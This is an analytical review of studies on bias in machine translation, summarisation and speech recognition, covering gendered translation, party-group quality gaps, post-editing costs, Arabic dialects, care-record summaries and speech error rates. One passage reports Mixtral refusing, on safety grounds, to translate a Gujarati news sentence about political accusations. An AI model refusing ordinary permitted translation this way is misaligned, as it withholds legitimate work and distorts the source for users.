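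The same study found that names are also a weak cue to grammatical gender. In sentences like "Gloria is the developer of the company", the three commercial systems used the right German noun for 98% to 99% of men's first names but only 58% to 84% of women's. Missing information partly explains this, since a first name doesn't always reveal a person's gender, but the researchers had chosen names strongly associated with one gender.

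### Authors who sound like someone else

Word choice can also change how readers picture the author. In *You Sound Just Like Your Father*, Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari (2020) used Google Translate, Bing and DeepL to translate online reviews by people of known age and gender, about 400 in each of five languages. They then used classifiers trained on other reviews to predict each author's gender and age from the text. If a translation preserved the author's style, the predictions should have been about the same before and after translation.

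For translations into English, these are the percentages of authors the classifiers labeled as women. The true figure was 50%, except for Italian, where it was 48%.

| Original language | Original text | Google | Bing | DeepL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 48% | 37% | 35% | 35% |
| Italian | 47% | 37% | 43% | 36% |
| Dutch | 49% | 47% | 47% | 44% |
| French | 47% | 49% | 48% | 49% |

German and Italian authors seemed clearly more male in English, Dutch authors slightly more so, and French authors not at all. Translation into English also made authors seem older, mainly because the classifier placed too many of them in their fifties. Hovy and colleagues think the most likely reason is that older men wrote a disproportionate share of the translation systems' training text.

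Translations from English were less consistent. The classifiers identified 40% to 43% of authors as women in Dutch and 41% to 45% in Italian, but 58% to 59% in German. So German authors sounded more male in English, and English-speaking authors sounded more female in German. A general pull towards male writing can't explain both. Part of the effect may come from the classifiers. They learned what male and female reviewers sound like separately for each language, so a neutral feature such as sentence length could count as male in one language and female in the other.

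The classifiers weren't very accurate even on original text, with F1 scores for gender of 0.62 to 0.66. They were also trained only on text that people wrote in the target language, and translated text tends to differ from original text in ways that have nothing to do with age or gender. Separating these effects would require human translations of the same reviews, which Hovy and colleagues didn't have.

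The effect, if it is real, is hard to attribute to any single sentence. Hovy and colleagues point out that "I am entirely pleased to see you" may accurately translate a lover's greeting but sounds wrong. Hovy later told Bocconi University, where he worked, that researchers had until recently concentrated on getting the content right, and that he understood developers were trying to address the problem of style.

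### Counting departures from a reference

While each of these studies looks at one kind of word or effect, *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* examines six types of bias in translations into English by open LLMs. Its program flags a translation when a name or a listed bias-related term differs from the human reference and the similarity score is below 0.75. A second LLM then judges whether each flagged translation is biased.

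| Type of bias | Flags from the program | Confirmed by the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural | 798 | 395 |
| Sociocultural | 744 | 341 |
| Gender | 265 | 162 |
| Racial | 66 | 9 |
| Religious | 24 | 16 |
| Social | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 1,902 | 928 |

The first column is a poor guide to how common bias is. The program counts a new place name as "sociocultural" bias and a new personal name as "gender" bias, so it can flag a system as biased when it has only got a city wrong. The list of cultural terms includes "rice", "tea" and "new year".

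People found bias much less often than the program or the LLM did. Two annotators independently reviewed each of 1,439 translations, and a third settled disagreements. They found bias in 313 (27%) of the 1,145 translations that the program had flagged, and in none of the 294 that it hadn't. They accepted only 35% of the cases that the LLM judge had confirmed. The 27% figure is probably too high for the full set, because the sample contained most of the cases on which the program and the LLM agreed but less than a third of the others. Weighting the two kinds of case by how often they occurred gives an estimate of about 20%, or roughly 370 of the 1,902 flags.

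One difficulty is that the method treats a single human translation as the standard. In one example, the reference has "I want to win at everything that I do in life", and the machine translation has "be successful" in place of "win". The LLM judge called this sociocultural bias, and the annotators disagreed. In another example, translated from Russian, a building on a riverbank is a "church" in the reference and a "temple" in the machine translation. The annotators counted this as religious bias. The Russian word was probably *khram*, which can mean either, so "temple" may be defensible as a literal translation even though an English reader would picture a different religion. The similarity score was 0.747, and a slightly higher score would have excluded the example from the results.

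The annotators also found religious bias where a translation from Kazakh used "Jesus" instead of "Christ", reasoning that "Christ" emphasises his divine role. Another pair of annotators might well have accepted both names. A reference translation can't settle such cases, because its translator also had to choose between acceptable words.

The similarity threshold can also cause the program to miss bias. Replacing "terrorist" with "militant" in a long sentence changes only one word, so the similarity would probably stay above 0.75 and the program wouldn't flag it. The study concludes that a translation can be accurate and still biased. This is surely right, but the study's method mostly finds bias in translations that differ a lot from the reference. That may also explain some of the variation between languages. The program raised 220 flags for translations from Gujarati and only 46 for those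 from German, but the models also translated Gujarati worse, and bad translations differ from the reference for many reasons.

In one published example, the LLM Mixtral cited safety guidelines in refusing to translate a Gujarati sentence, which reported that the Indian politician Arvind Kejriwal had accused leaders of the BJP, a rival party, of serious crimes. A model that often refused such sentences would make political debate seem tamer than it is in the source, even if every translation it did produce was perfect.

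### Human translators choose words too

Human translators also have to choose between "militant" and "terrorist", and they have politics of their own. This counts against the third premise, since it means that acceptable translations by competent people can differ in ways that matter. It also challenges the idea that machine translation is more biased than human translation. Most of the studies above can't address that idea, because they compare machine output with the source or with other machine output.

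Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, directly compare human and machine translation, though they study emotional language in general rather than contested political terms. They compared the Kremlin's official English translations of the Russian president's press conferences at G8 and G20 summits from 2000 to 2015 with Google Translate's translations of the transcripts. They used word lists to count positive words, negative words and "epistemic" words, which express how certain or subjective a statement is.

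Human and machine translation both altered the tone. The Russian transcripts used emotive words less than Russian media texts normally do, but both English versions used them about as often as ordinary English does. The changes between presidential terms were larger in the human translation than in the Russian text, and largest in the machine translation. So human translators also pulled the text towards the norms of the target language, as ChatGPT-4 seems to have done with Hebrew and English, but less strongly.

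The human translators also used more synonyms than the source, while Google Translate used fewer and repeated the most common ones. Comstock and colleagues found the same pattern in three classic Russian novels, though the difference between human and machine translations was statistically significant only for epistemic words. The press conferences are a small sample, and the Kremlin's translators worked for one of the parties, so their translations aren't a neutral standard. The study also doesn't measure whether the changes favoured anyone.

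Newer systems may translate more like people do. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) compares human and machine translations in 54 languages and finds that machines translate more literally, though recent LLMs have narrowed the gap considerably. When asked to revise their own translations repeatedly, LLMs made them less literal each time. Freer translation often reads better, but it also involves more choices of wording. A literal system would tend to keep "Judea and Samaria" from the source, while a freer one might use the name its readers expect. Older systems may therefore have avoided some political shifts by translating literally, though none of these studies tested that.

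If a hundred translators with different views each translate one article, their preferences may partly cancel out, whereas a single system translating all hundred can repeat the same preference in every article. News organisations also make their writers' word choices uniform through style guides, with rules on whether to use "terrorist", for example, but editors set those rules deliberately and can defend them to readers who complain.

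*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) notes that, under today's influential ethical frameworks, what a translator should do depends on the text and the situation. A court interpreter should normally keep a witness's loaded word, because the judge needs to know what the witness said, but a news agency may have good reasons to put the same word in quotation marks or replace it. A human translator usually knows who the client is and can add a note explaining a difficult term. An LLM can take the client into account and add notes if the user tells it to, but Asscher and colleagues found that models vary in how well they apply a requested ethical approach when it conflicts with others.

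## Unequal translation quality and who bears the cost

Suppose two members of a parliament speak in a debate, and a journalist reads both speeches in machine translation. One translation is clear, but the other drops a "not" and garbles several sentences, so its speaker seems confused. Neither translation contains a stereotype, an insult or a loaded word, and a reviewer would call the mistakes ordinary errors. But if the system regularly makes more of them for one group of speakers, that group gets worse service, which contradicts the fourth premise, that errors fall evenly on all groups.

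### Party groups in the European Parliament

Lerner and Yvon looked for such a pattern in their 2025 study of European Parliament speeches. They matched sentences from speeches given from 2009 to 2011 across 21 languages and recorded each speaker's party group. Five open LLMs, the largest with 70 billion parameters, then translated 23,386 sentences from each language into each of the other 20. This gives 420 language pairs and about 9.8 million translations per model.

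The researchers scored the translations with BLEU and with COMET, a neural model that estimates quality from the source, the output and a human translation. Neither measure's scores are comparable across language pairs. A BLEU score of 25 would be high for a translation into Finnish and low for one into English, so a simple average could mislead.

They therefore used the Borda count, a method from voting. For each language pair, they ranked the eight party groups by translation quality, gave 0 points to the worst and 7 to the best, and then averaged the points over all 420 pairs. Suppose a group came last in 300 pairs, second to last in 100 and first in 20. Its average would be

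$$\frac{300 \times 0 + 100 \times 1 + 20 \times 7}{420} \approx 0.57.$$

If a model treated all groups alike, the rankings would be random and each group would average about 3.5. These are the results for the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, with the groups arranged roughly from left to right:

| Party group | Points by BLEU | Points by COMET |
|---|---|---|
| United Left/Nordic Green Left | 1.06 | 0.34 |
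| Socialists and Democrats | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 3.81 | 1.06 |
| Liberals and Democrats | 4.73 | 5.16 |
| European People's Party | 4.65 | 5.81 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 3.33 | 4.32 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy | 3.33 | 3.44 |
| Members without a group | 2.00 | 2.40 |

All five models did best on the three largest groups, which were the centre-right People's Party, the Socialists and the Liberals. They did badly on the United Left and on members without a group, so they didn't favour the left or the right. The Greens were close to average by BLEU but near the bottom by COMET.

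A Borda count measures how consistent a difference is, but not how large. A group gets the same points whether it leads by 0.1 BLEU points or by 5. Llama-3.1-70B's BLEU scores averaged about 25.5 for the Socialists and 24.1 for the United Left across the 21 target languages. Few readers would notice such a gap in a single speech. The same model scored 48.7 from Spanish into English and 33.2 from Lithuanian into English, a gap about ten times as large.

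The United Left may also have talked about subjects that are harder to translate. Lerner and Yvon checked this using the parliamentary committee recorded for each speech as a stand-in for its topic. Party still had a separate, statistically significant effect in 255 to 331 of the 420 pairs by BLEU, depending on the model, and in at least 405 by COMET. In a similar check on the language the politician originally spoke in, party had a separate effect in 179 to 287 pairs by BLEU.

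They didn't check whether style contributes to the gap. Politicians from outsider parties may use more sarcasm or longer sentences, for example. The human translations could also contribute. If the Parliament's translators handled some groups' speeches more freely, an equally good machine translation of those speeches would get a lower BLEU score.

The agreement across 420 pairs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because every pair uses the same sentences. If the United Left's speeches were unusually difficult in 2011, they would probably be difficult in most languages. Lerner and Yvon say human judges should confirm the results on a smaller sample. A larger model may not solve the problem, since Llama's 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions ranked the parties almost identically.

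### The cost of a feminine translation

Comparing two versions of the same text largely avoids the problem of unequal difficulty. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues did this in their experiment with 74 professional translators and 14 high-school students, who corrected Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. The sentences came from Wikipedia biographies and TED talks.

For each sentence, one participant made sure that the translation referred to a woman, and another made sure that it referred to a man. Every participant did some of each, but nobody corrected the same sentence twice or knew the purpose of the study. The editing software recorded the time. These are the totals for each set of 250 sentences:

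| Text and target language | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Sentences changed, feminine | Sentences changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies with gender specified, Italian | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 142 | 83 |
| Talks with gender open, Italian | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 226 | 58 |
| Biographies with gender open, Italian | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 243 | 70 |
| Biographies with gender open, Spanish | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 242 | 93 |
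| Biographies with gender open, German | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 228 | 40 |
| Biographies with gender open, Italian (students) | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 242 | 38 |

On average, the feminine versions needed about 13 edits per 100 words, compared with 4 for the masculine versions. Most of the extra work came from sentences that left the person's gender open, where Google Translate usually chose the masculine. The gap was smaller when the English specified the gender, as in "She was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore", but the feminine versions of those sentences still took 36% longer to edit.

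The recorded times probably exaggerate the difference. The researchers counted zero seconds for every sentence a participant left unchanged, even though the participant had to read it to decide that it needed no correction. Many more of the masculine sentences needed no change, so the masculine totals leave out more reading time. Every test sentence also referred to a person whose gender had to be expressed in translation. That is realistic for a biography or a CV, but the gap would be much smaller in a washing-machine manual.

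To estimate the cost, Savoldi and colleagues applied typical industry prices to the Italian texts that professionals had corrected, which averaged 5,629 words. The full rate is €0.09 per word. Under one common scheme, a translator gets 35% of that for correcting a text that needs fewer than 10 edits per 100 words, and 40% if it needs 10 to 20. The masculine version averaged 4.6 edits per 100 words and would cost €177.30. The feminine version averaged 10.9 and would cost €202.63, or 14% more. This difference depends heavily on the threshold, since both versions would have cost the same if the feminine one had averaged 9.9 edits.

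Another common scheme bases the price only on the length of the source text. The client then pays €177.30 for either version, and the translator is not paid for the extra time the feminine version takes. Based on the recorded times, that version would take about 2 hours 43 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for the masculine one.

Automatic scores don't measure this burden well. Savoldi and colleagues also scored the output against feminine and masculine reference translations, subtracted the masculine BLEU score from the feminine one, and compared the result with how much extra work the feminine versions needed. For individual sentences, the correlation was only −0.19 with the extra edits and −0.18 with the extra time. (A negative correlation is what one would expect, because a higher BLEU score should mean less work.)

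Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with LLMs. Savoldi and colleagues left out ChatGPT because most people still used dedicated services for translation. The extra work probably remains, since Murillo and colleagues found in 2026 that recent LLMs still favour masculine forms when the source leaves gender open.

The closest newer test, from the same study, is automatic. Murillo and colleagues wrote masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences and had systems including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 translate them into Basque. Basque has no grammatical gender, so the systems couldn't default to masculine forms, and any gap between the two versions would reflect general translation quality. Some systems translated the masculine versions slightly better. Without human editors, the test can't show whether such a small difference creates extra work.

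Better editing tools could also reduce this burden. Měchura notes in the proceedings of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026) that Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple have introduced features that rewrite a translation in another gender or form of address. He is redeveloping his own tool, Fairslator, so that users can accept such a change with one click.

### Rarely written languages and dialects

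The gaps between languages are much larger than those between parties. Alastruey and colleagues grouped languages by how much training material exists for them. They scored translations from 0 to 100 with chrF++, which measures overlap with a human translation in short strings of letters and words. The results below are for one of their own models, a specialised LLM with 8 billion parameters.

| Training material for the language | Into English | From English |
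|---|---|---|
| High | 65.1 | 60.7 |
| Medium | 53.5 | 45.8 |
| Low | 38.7 | 30.8 |
| Very low | 27.6 | 18.8 |
| Zero | 21.6 | 12.6 |

Scores are more reliable to compare for translation into English, because the output is always in the same language. Translation from English involves many target languages, and the measure may give some of them lower scores for equally good translations.

Alastruey and colleagues also used Bible translations to estimate how many of 1,560 languages their models could translate into English. About 130 reached a level they call good, and about 440 reached a passable level, at which most sentences keep their core meaning. When translating from English, rival systems produced close to random output beyond their best 300 to 400 languages, while the new models did better than that for about 1,200. Someone who speaks a small language may therefore be unable to read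 English speakers' posts in translation, even if they can roughly understand hers.

Translation quality also varies within a language. Arabic speakers mostly use Modern Standard Arabic for formal writing but mainly use dialects in everyday communication (El Mekki, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026, *AlexandriaX 2026*). Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, tested various LLMs on 15 dialects and the standard language. Most of the models could translate dialects into English well, but many had trouble writing in dialect and produced the standard language instead.

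GPT-4.1-mini's translations into Arabic dialects scored higher when the prompt named the dialect, but large differences between dialects remained. When the prompt asked only for Arabic, the translations got a BLEU score of 6.0 against Egyptian references and 2.6 against Tunisian ones. Naming the dialect raised these scores to 23.6 and 7.6, while Palestinian reached 20.9 and Moroccan 10.6.

These numbers make the translations look worse than they are. Dialects have no standard spelling, so a correct translation may match the reference poorly. In a manual check of 100 Egyptian sentences, GPT-4.1-mini scored 96 out of 100 for both accuracy and use of the right dialect. Another model, EuroLLM, scored 93 for accuracy but only 36 for dialect, so it usually conveyed the meaning in the wrong variety of Arabic. Jon and colleagues didn't check Tunisian this way, so it isn't clear how much of its low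 score reflects bad translation. They also warn that some models may have seen the test sentences in training.

The choice of metric can make the problem worse. Jon and colleagues found that COMET mostly gave higher scores to translations into standard Arabic, even when the task was to write in a dialect. A developer who used COMET to choose between models could therefore pick the one that was worse at writing in dialects.

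### An arrest over a greeting

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself on Facebook, smiling beside a bulldozer with a coffee and a cigarette. His caption wished people good morning in Arabic. Israeli police arrested him after Facebook automatically translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017).

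A police spokeswoman confirmed that officers had arrested the man on suspicion of incitement and released him when they realised their mistake (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*). Haaretz claimed that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. The police would neither confirm nor deny the newspaper's other details, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). Gizmodo reported that the police questioned him for several hours. Facebook apologised to the man and his family.

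The error may have come from the difference between colloquial and formal Arabic. Magid notes that the colloquial greeting differs by only one letter from a phrase meaning "hurt them". In the comments on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a reader suggested that the greeting was more common in everyday speech than in formal Arabic, so the system might not have seen it in training. Another reader found a rare dictionary meaning of the verb, "to attack by morning". These explanations are guesses by people outside Facebook.

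The translation was only one cause of the arrest. The police also took the bulldozer as a sign of a planned attack, because attackers had used such vehicles before. They could have asked an Arabic speaker to read the short caption. But the arrested man hadn't asked for the translation and had no chance to correct it. In the post-editing experiment, by contrast, someone checked the output before using it.

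The Facebook case shows that equal error rates wouldn't guarantee equal harm. If the system had made the same mistake with a Danish builder's greeting, the police probably wouldn't have come to his building site. A single case can't show, however, that Facebook mistranslated Palestinians more often than other users.

### Whether unequal quality is bias

Some researchers call such gaps bias. Lerner and Yvon treat party membership as a "protected attribute", a characteristic that shouldn't affect how well a system works, as others do with gender. In her keynote at the 2026 workshop on gender-inclusive translation, Odette Scharenborg used the word "bias" for speech recognition that works worse for some groups of speakers. This usage focuses on the people affected. A woman correcting her biography loses the same extra hour whether the cause is a stereotype or a shortage of feminine forms in the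 training data.

One objection is that some texts are harder to translate. Lithuanian and Estonian were among the worst-translated languages in the parliamentary study, and Lerner and Yvon mention the languages' complex word forms as a possible reason, along with differences in training data. Developers also can't collect text that nobody has written. If every gap in quality counted as bias, every system would be biased against someone, and the word would no longer distinguish a prejudiced system from a limited one. Equal scores would also be a poor goal, since a company could achieve them by making its English translations worse.

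But developers can influence the size of many of these gaps. *DiaLLM* (2026), a study of English dialects in LLMs that doesn't test translation, attributes models' weaker performance on dialects to training data that favours majority forms of a language. The competition that El Mekki and colleagues ran shows how much a little data can help. Its main training set had no Libyan or Sudanese Arabic. When the winning team trained an extra component on examples of these two dialects, its average score over 13 varieties rose from 29.6 to 30.4. If the other 11 scores stayed the same, the two dialects gained an average of about 5 points each.

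The case for calling a gap bias is strongest when the texts are equally difficult and differ only in the group they describe. The post-editing experiment comes close, especially for the biographies that specified gender. Calling the party results bias seems premature until someone has ruled out differences in style. For languages and dialects, the term fits the part of the gap that developers could close with reasonable effort, though nobody has measured its size.

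The fourth premise is false under either usage, because it says only that errors fall evenly.

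## Bias in summaries, speech transcripts and enlarged images

Translation is one of several tasks in which an input limits the output, but how the output can vary differs by task. A summary has to drop most of its source. A speech transcript should keep every word, and an enlarged photograph needs detail that the small one doesn't contain.

### Gender in news summaries

The best evidence that a source limits bias comes from the experiment in which Steen and Markert tested their own intuition about news summaries. They first had to decide what to expect of a fair system. One could ask it to mention men and women equally often, but it would then have to correct any imbalance in the article, which conflicts with faithfulness. They asked only that it add no imbalance of its own, so they were measuring introduced bias and not carried-over bias. They looked for it in three forms:

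- Inclusion bias means that a person's gender affects whether the summary mentions them.
- Hallucination bias means that the people a summary invents are mostly of one gender.
- Representation bias means that summaries of otherwise identical articles differ in any way with the gender of the people in them. Some such differences are harmless, so this is more of a warning sign.

Ordinary news articles were a poor test. In two standard collections, CNN/DM and XSum, 62% and 74% of the gendered words were male. Articles with more male words were often about sport, and those with more female words were often about family. To show how this misleads, Steen and Markert built crude summarisers. One picked three sentences at random. Another, called "Sexist", picked the sentences with the most male words from sport articles and the most female words from family articles. On a scale where zero means equal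 numbers of male and female words, the random one scored 0.15 on CNN/DM and the sexist one 0.02. The sexist one looked fairer because it increased the proportion of female words in family summaries, while sport articles had few female words to leave out.

They therefore made their own inputs from 683 news articles in which annotators had already marked every person and every word referring to them. A program changed the first names, pronouns and titles but kept the surnames. Twenty versions of each article gave 13,660 inputs in which half of the people were men and half were women. In a second set of the same size, everyone in an article had the same gender.

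Seven models summarised these articles. BART and Pegasus, which are built for summarising, each had one version trained on CNN/DM and one on XSum. The other three were chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

The inclusion score compares odds. If summaries mention a share $p_m$ of the men in the articles and a share $p_w$ of the women, the score is

$$\frac{p_m/(1-p_m)}{p_w/(1-p_w)} - 1,$$

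with the larger odds on top. Zero means no bias. If a system mentioned 25% of the men and 20% of the women, it would score 0.33.

The hallucination score is the distance between the male share of invented people and one half, so it can't exceed 0.5. For representation bias, a program removes names and gendered pronouns, then checks whether each summary is more similar to summaries of same-gender versions of the article than to those of other-gender versions. A score of 0 means this happens no more often than chance, and 1 means it always happens.

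| System | Inclusion | Hallucination | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DM | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| BART, XSum | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Pegasus, CNN/DM | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Pegasus, XSum | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

Gender barely affected which people the summaries mentioned. Even the highest inclusion score, 0.04, corresponds to a gap of less than one percentage point if a system mentions about a fifth of the people. The measure could detect bias, since the score of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose to 0.71 when Steen and Markert told it to focus on women.

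Between 81% and 94% of the invented people were men, but many of them weren't wholly invented. The articles date from the time of Mikhail Gorbachev and George Bush, and models sometimes restored a politician's real name after the researchers had changed it, or supplied a first name that the article left out. Most of Llama 2's cases are of this kind. In these cases the models failed to follow the source, and the names were mostly men's because the news of the period was mostly about men. BART and Pegasus also credited articles to real journalists who hadn't written them, most of them men. The XSum version of BART wrongly credited one BBC contributor 352 times.

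The representation scores helped reveal a smaller but clearer case of stereotyping. When Steen and Markert read the summaries that differed most, they found that the XSum version of BART had used "first woman" or "first female" 23 times to describe women in powerful jobs, but "first man" only once and "first male" never. One summary described an executive named Melissa Levin as the company's first female executive, which the article didn't say.

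They repeated the inclusion test with names that Americans associate with Black or white people. Six of the seven models again scored between 0.01 and 0.04, but the XSum version of BART scored 0.17, favouring people with Black-associated names.

These results support the argument for the task they cover, but news articles make that task easy. Reporters put the main facts first, so a model can choose content well by staying close to the opening. Steen and Markert warn that bias may appear where content is harder to choose.

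### Care records

Social workers' notes on older people have no such standard order, and omitting something from a summary of them can affect someone's care. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used notes that a London local authority had recorded between 2010 and 2020. Each described one person's needs in 200 to 500 words. He had Llama 3 write a version of each note with the person's gender changed. He discarded pairs that differed in any other way, and notes that wouldn't make sense for the other gender, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, which left 617 pairs. Llama 3, Google's Gemma and the older models BART and T5 then summarised both versions of each note at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

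Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women in themes or word choice, but Gemma's showed many. Gemma used words about physical health about 5% more often for men, and words about mental health about 8% more often. "Unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 and 105 times. Of 19 uses of "disabled", 18 were about men. In one pair of summaries, the man's included delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's had "health complications". In another, the man's summary described an 84-year-old with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, while the woman's, based on the same notes, described her as independent despite her limitations.

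Rickman picked these examples because they differ sharply, and the average difference is much smaller. Still, councils allocate care by need, so even a modest tendency to play down women's needs could matter. He didn't test whether care staff would make different decisions after reading the summaries.

By one common measure, Gemma was kinder to women. Programs that score how positive a text sounds rated its summaries of women higher, because those summaries contained less about illness. A positive tone is no advantage to someone who needs help washing. (Rickman also had to drop one of his three scoring programs, because it rated identical notes differently when only the gender changed.)

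To see whether the differences came from invention or omission, he searched for cases where any of 54 medical terms appeared in a summary but not in the notes. In about 1.6 million checks, he found 18 invented diagnoses, 11 about women and 7 about men. So the differences came mostly from Gemma leaving out or blurring what the notes said about women.

This weakens Steen and Markert's version of the argument, that a source limits bias as long as the summary is faithful. "Health complications" is a true description of delirium and a chest infection. A summary can contain nothing false and still serve women worse, so preventing hallucinations, a remedy they suggest, wouldn't have fixed Gemma's summaries. Their inclusion score wouldn't have detected the problem either, because every summary mentions the one person its care record is about, and the bias lies in which facts about that person the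 summary keeps.

Llama 3 summarised the same notes without a measurable difference, so the task alone didn't produce the bias. This doesn't show that Llama 3 is unbiased in other uses. Rickman cites a study that found relatively high gender bias in Llama 3's summaries of Wikipedia content.

### Summaries and decisions from the same text

In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) worked with the Dutch employment agency to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on two tasks using the same texts. The texts were 70 short requests, such as applications for a mortgage, a visa or an organ transplant, each with arguments for and against. The researchers varied the applicant's age, gender and background, in both English and Dutch, and asked the models either to answer "Yes" or "No" or to summarise the request.

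Both models' decisions were clearly biased and tended to favour women, younger people and African Americans, especially when the text stated these characteristics than when a name only suggested them. The largest gap was in GPT-4o's answers in Dutch, where the average probability of "Yes" was 19 percentage points higher for African Americans than for European Americans. That figure covers only the 10 requests on which the model wasn't already almost certain.

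To test the summaries, Huijzer and Chen removed the words that revealed who the applicant was and asked the model to decide again, using only the summary. If the summaries had made one group's case sound stronger, the decisions should have differed between groups, but they hardly did. Of 64 comparisons with the reference group, 65-year-old European American men, one was statistically significant, a small advantage for 25-year-olds in GPT-3.5's English summaries. Chance alone would produce about three such results at the usual threshold. The summaries also differed negligibly between groups in length, tone and similarity to the original text.

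This result supports the argument less strongly than it first appears to. The bias disappeared when the model had to restate the text, but the biased task was the one with less freedom. A yes-or-no answer has at most one bit of entropy, while a summary can take countless forms. Bias seems to depend on whether the input determines the answer. The requests contained the facts that a summary needed, but they were written to be balanced, so they didn't determine whether to approve the mortgage. In that respect, deciding on an evenly argued request is like choosing a pronoun for a doctor of unknown gender.

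The texts averaged only 120 words, so the models had little to leave out. The test would also miss any difference in wording that didn't change the second decision.

### Summaries of many people's opinions

A system that summarises dozens of posts has to drop most of them and still convey how common each view is. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, tested whether systems do this, using sets of 20 political tweets that were split between left-leaning and right-leaning either evenly or 75 to 25 in one direction or the other. A classifier labelled each statement in the summary as left or right. They define a fair summary as one that keeps the proportions of the input.

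Their bias score equals the left-leaning share of the input minus the left-leaning share of the summary. They tested nine versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2 before any training on tweets. When three quarters of the tweets leaned left, the scores ranged from −0.04 to 0.12, so the summaries were between 63% and 79% left-leaning. When three quarters leaned right, the scores ranged from −0.20 to −0.35, so the summaries were still roughly 45% to 60% left-leaning.

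Training the models to summarise tweets often made this worse. After standard training, the large version of BART scored −0.47 on the mostly right-leaning sets, which means about 72% of its statements leaned left although only 25% of the tweets did. Methods that adjust fewer of the model's parameters often did less damage.

Classifier errors would pull the measured shares towards an even split, which could explain part of the gap, but it isn't obvious why they would affect right-leaning sets so much more than left-leaning ones. The age of the models is a more serious limit, because GPT-2 and its contemporaries were poor summarisers and the results may not hold for current LLMs.

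The order of the posts matters too. In *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) used 25 topics with 90 tweets each, 30 in African-American English, 30 in Hispanic-aligned language and 30 in White-aligned language. Seven models summarised each topic in five sentences. They measured how similar each summary was to each group's tweets, and used the gap between the highest and lowest similarity to measure unfairness.

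The average gap was 0.04 when the tweets were in mixed order. When the researchers put all of one group's tweets first, it rose to between 0.09 and 0.14, usually in favour of that group. BART's gap rose from 0.01 to 0.23 when the White-aligned tweets came first. The usual measures of summary quality stayed about the same, so a developer who relied on them wouldn't have noticed the larger gap.

The order barely affected Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the test, which had a gap of 0.05 or 0.06 every time. Its summaries were always closest to the White-aligned tweets and furthest from those in African-American English. Part of that small difference may come from the measure, since a summary written in standard English will resemble standard English more closely whatever opinions it reports.

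The summarisation results differ partly because some sources show more clearly than others what is important. The opening of a news article is a strong guide, but a set of ninety tweets has no equivalent, so a model selects content on some other basis, such as which tweets came first or which most resemble its training data.

### Error rates in speech recognition

Transcribing speech is in some ways the most constrained of these tasks. The output is in the speaker's own language, there is little freedom to choose between synonyms, and most recordings have only one correct transcript, or close to it. Bias can therefore arise mainly through errors that are more common for some speakers than others, and through added words that nobody said.

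Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched 2,141 snippets from each group by the speaker's age and gender and by length, almost 20 hours in total. The standard measure is the word error rate,

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

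where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words that the system substituted, deleted and inserted, and $N$ is the number of words the person said.

The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, at 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple's was the least accurate, at 0.45 and 0.23. If we consider a transcript useless when its error rate is above 0.5, that was the result for 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers'. Black men had the highest average error rate, 0.41.

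Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause. A speech recogniser has to match sounds to words and predict which words tend to follow each other. At least 98% of the words that either group used appeared somewhere in the systems' transcripts, so vocabulary wasn't the problem. Word order generally wasn't the problem either. The commercial language models were secret, but GPT-2 and two similar public models predicted the Black speakers' words better than the white speakers', even though they assigned low probabilities to constructions such as "he a pastor". Finally, the researchers compared 206 pairs of short phrases in which a Black and a white speaker had said the same words. Most of the systems still made about twice as many errors for the Black speakers. That leaves pronunciation and rhythm as the cause, probably because developers had trained the systems on too few recordings of Black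 speakers.

The white speakers were all from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so region could explain some of the difference in error rates. But error rates were higher in snippets with more features of African American English. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used few of these features, the median error rate for their speech was 0.20, close to the 0.18 for white speakers in Sacramento.

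Identical phrases had different error rates, which is the clearest counterexample to the fourth premise in this field. The correct output was the same, so neither difficult wording nor a loose human reference can explain the difference.

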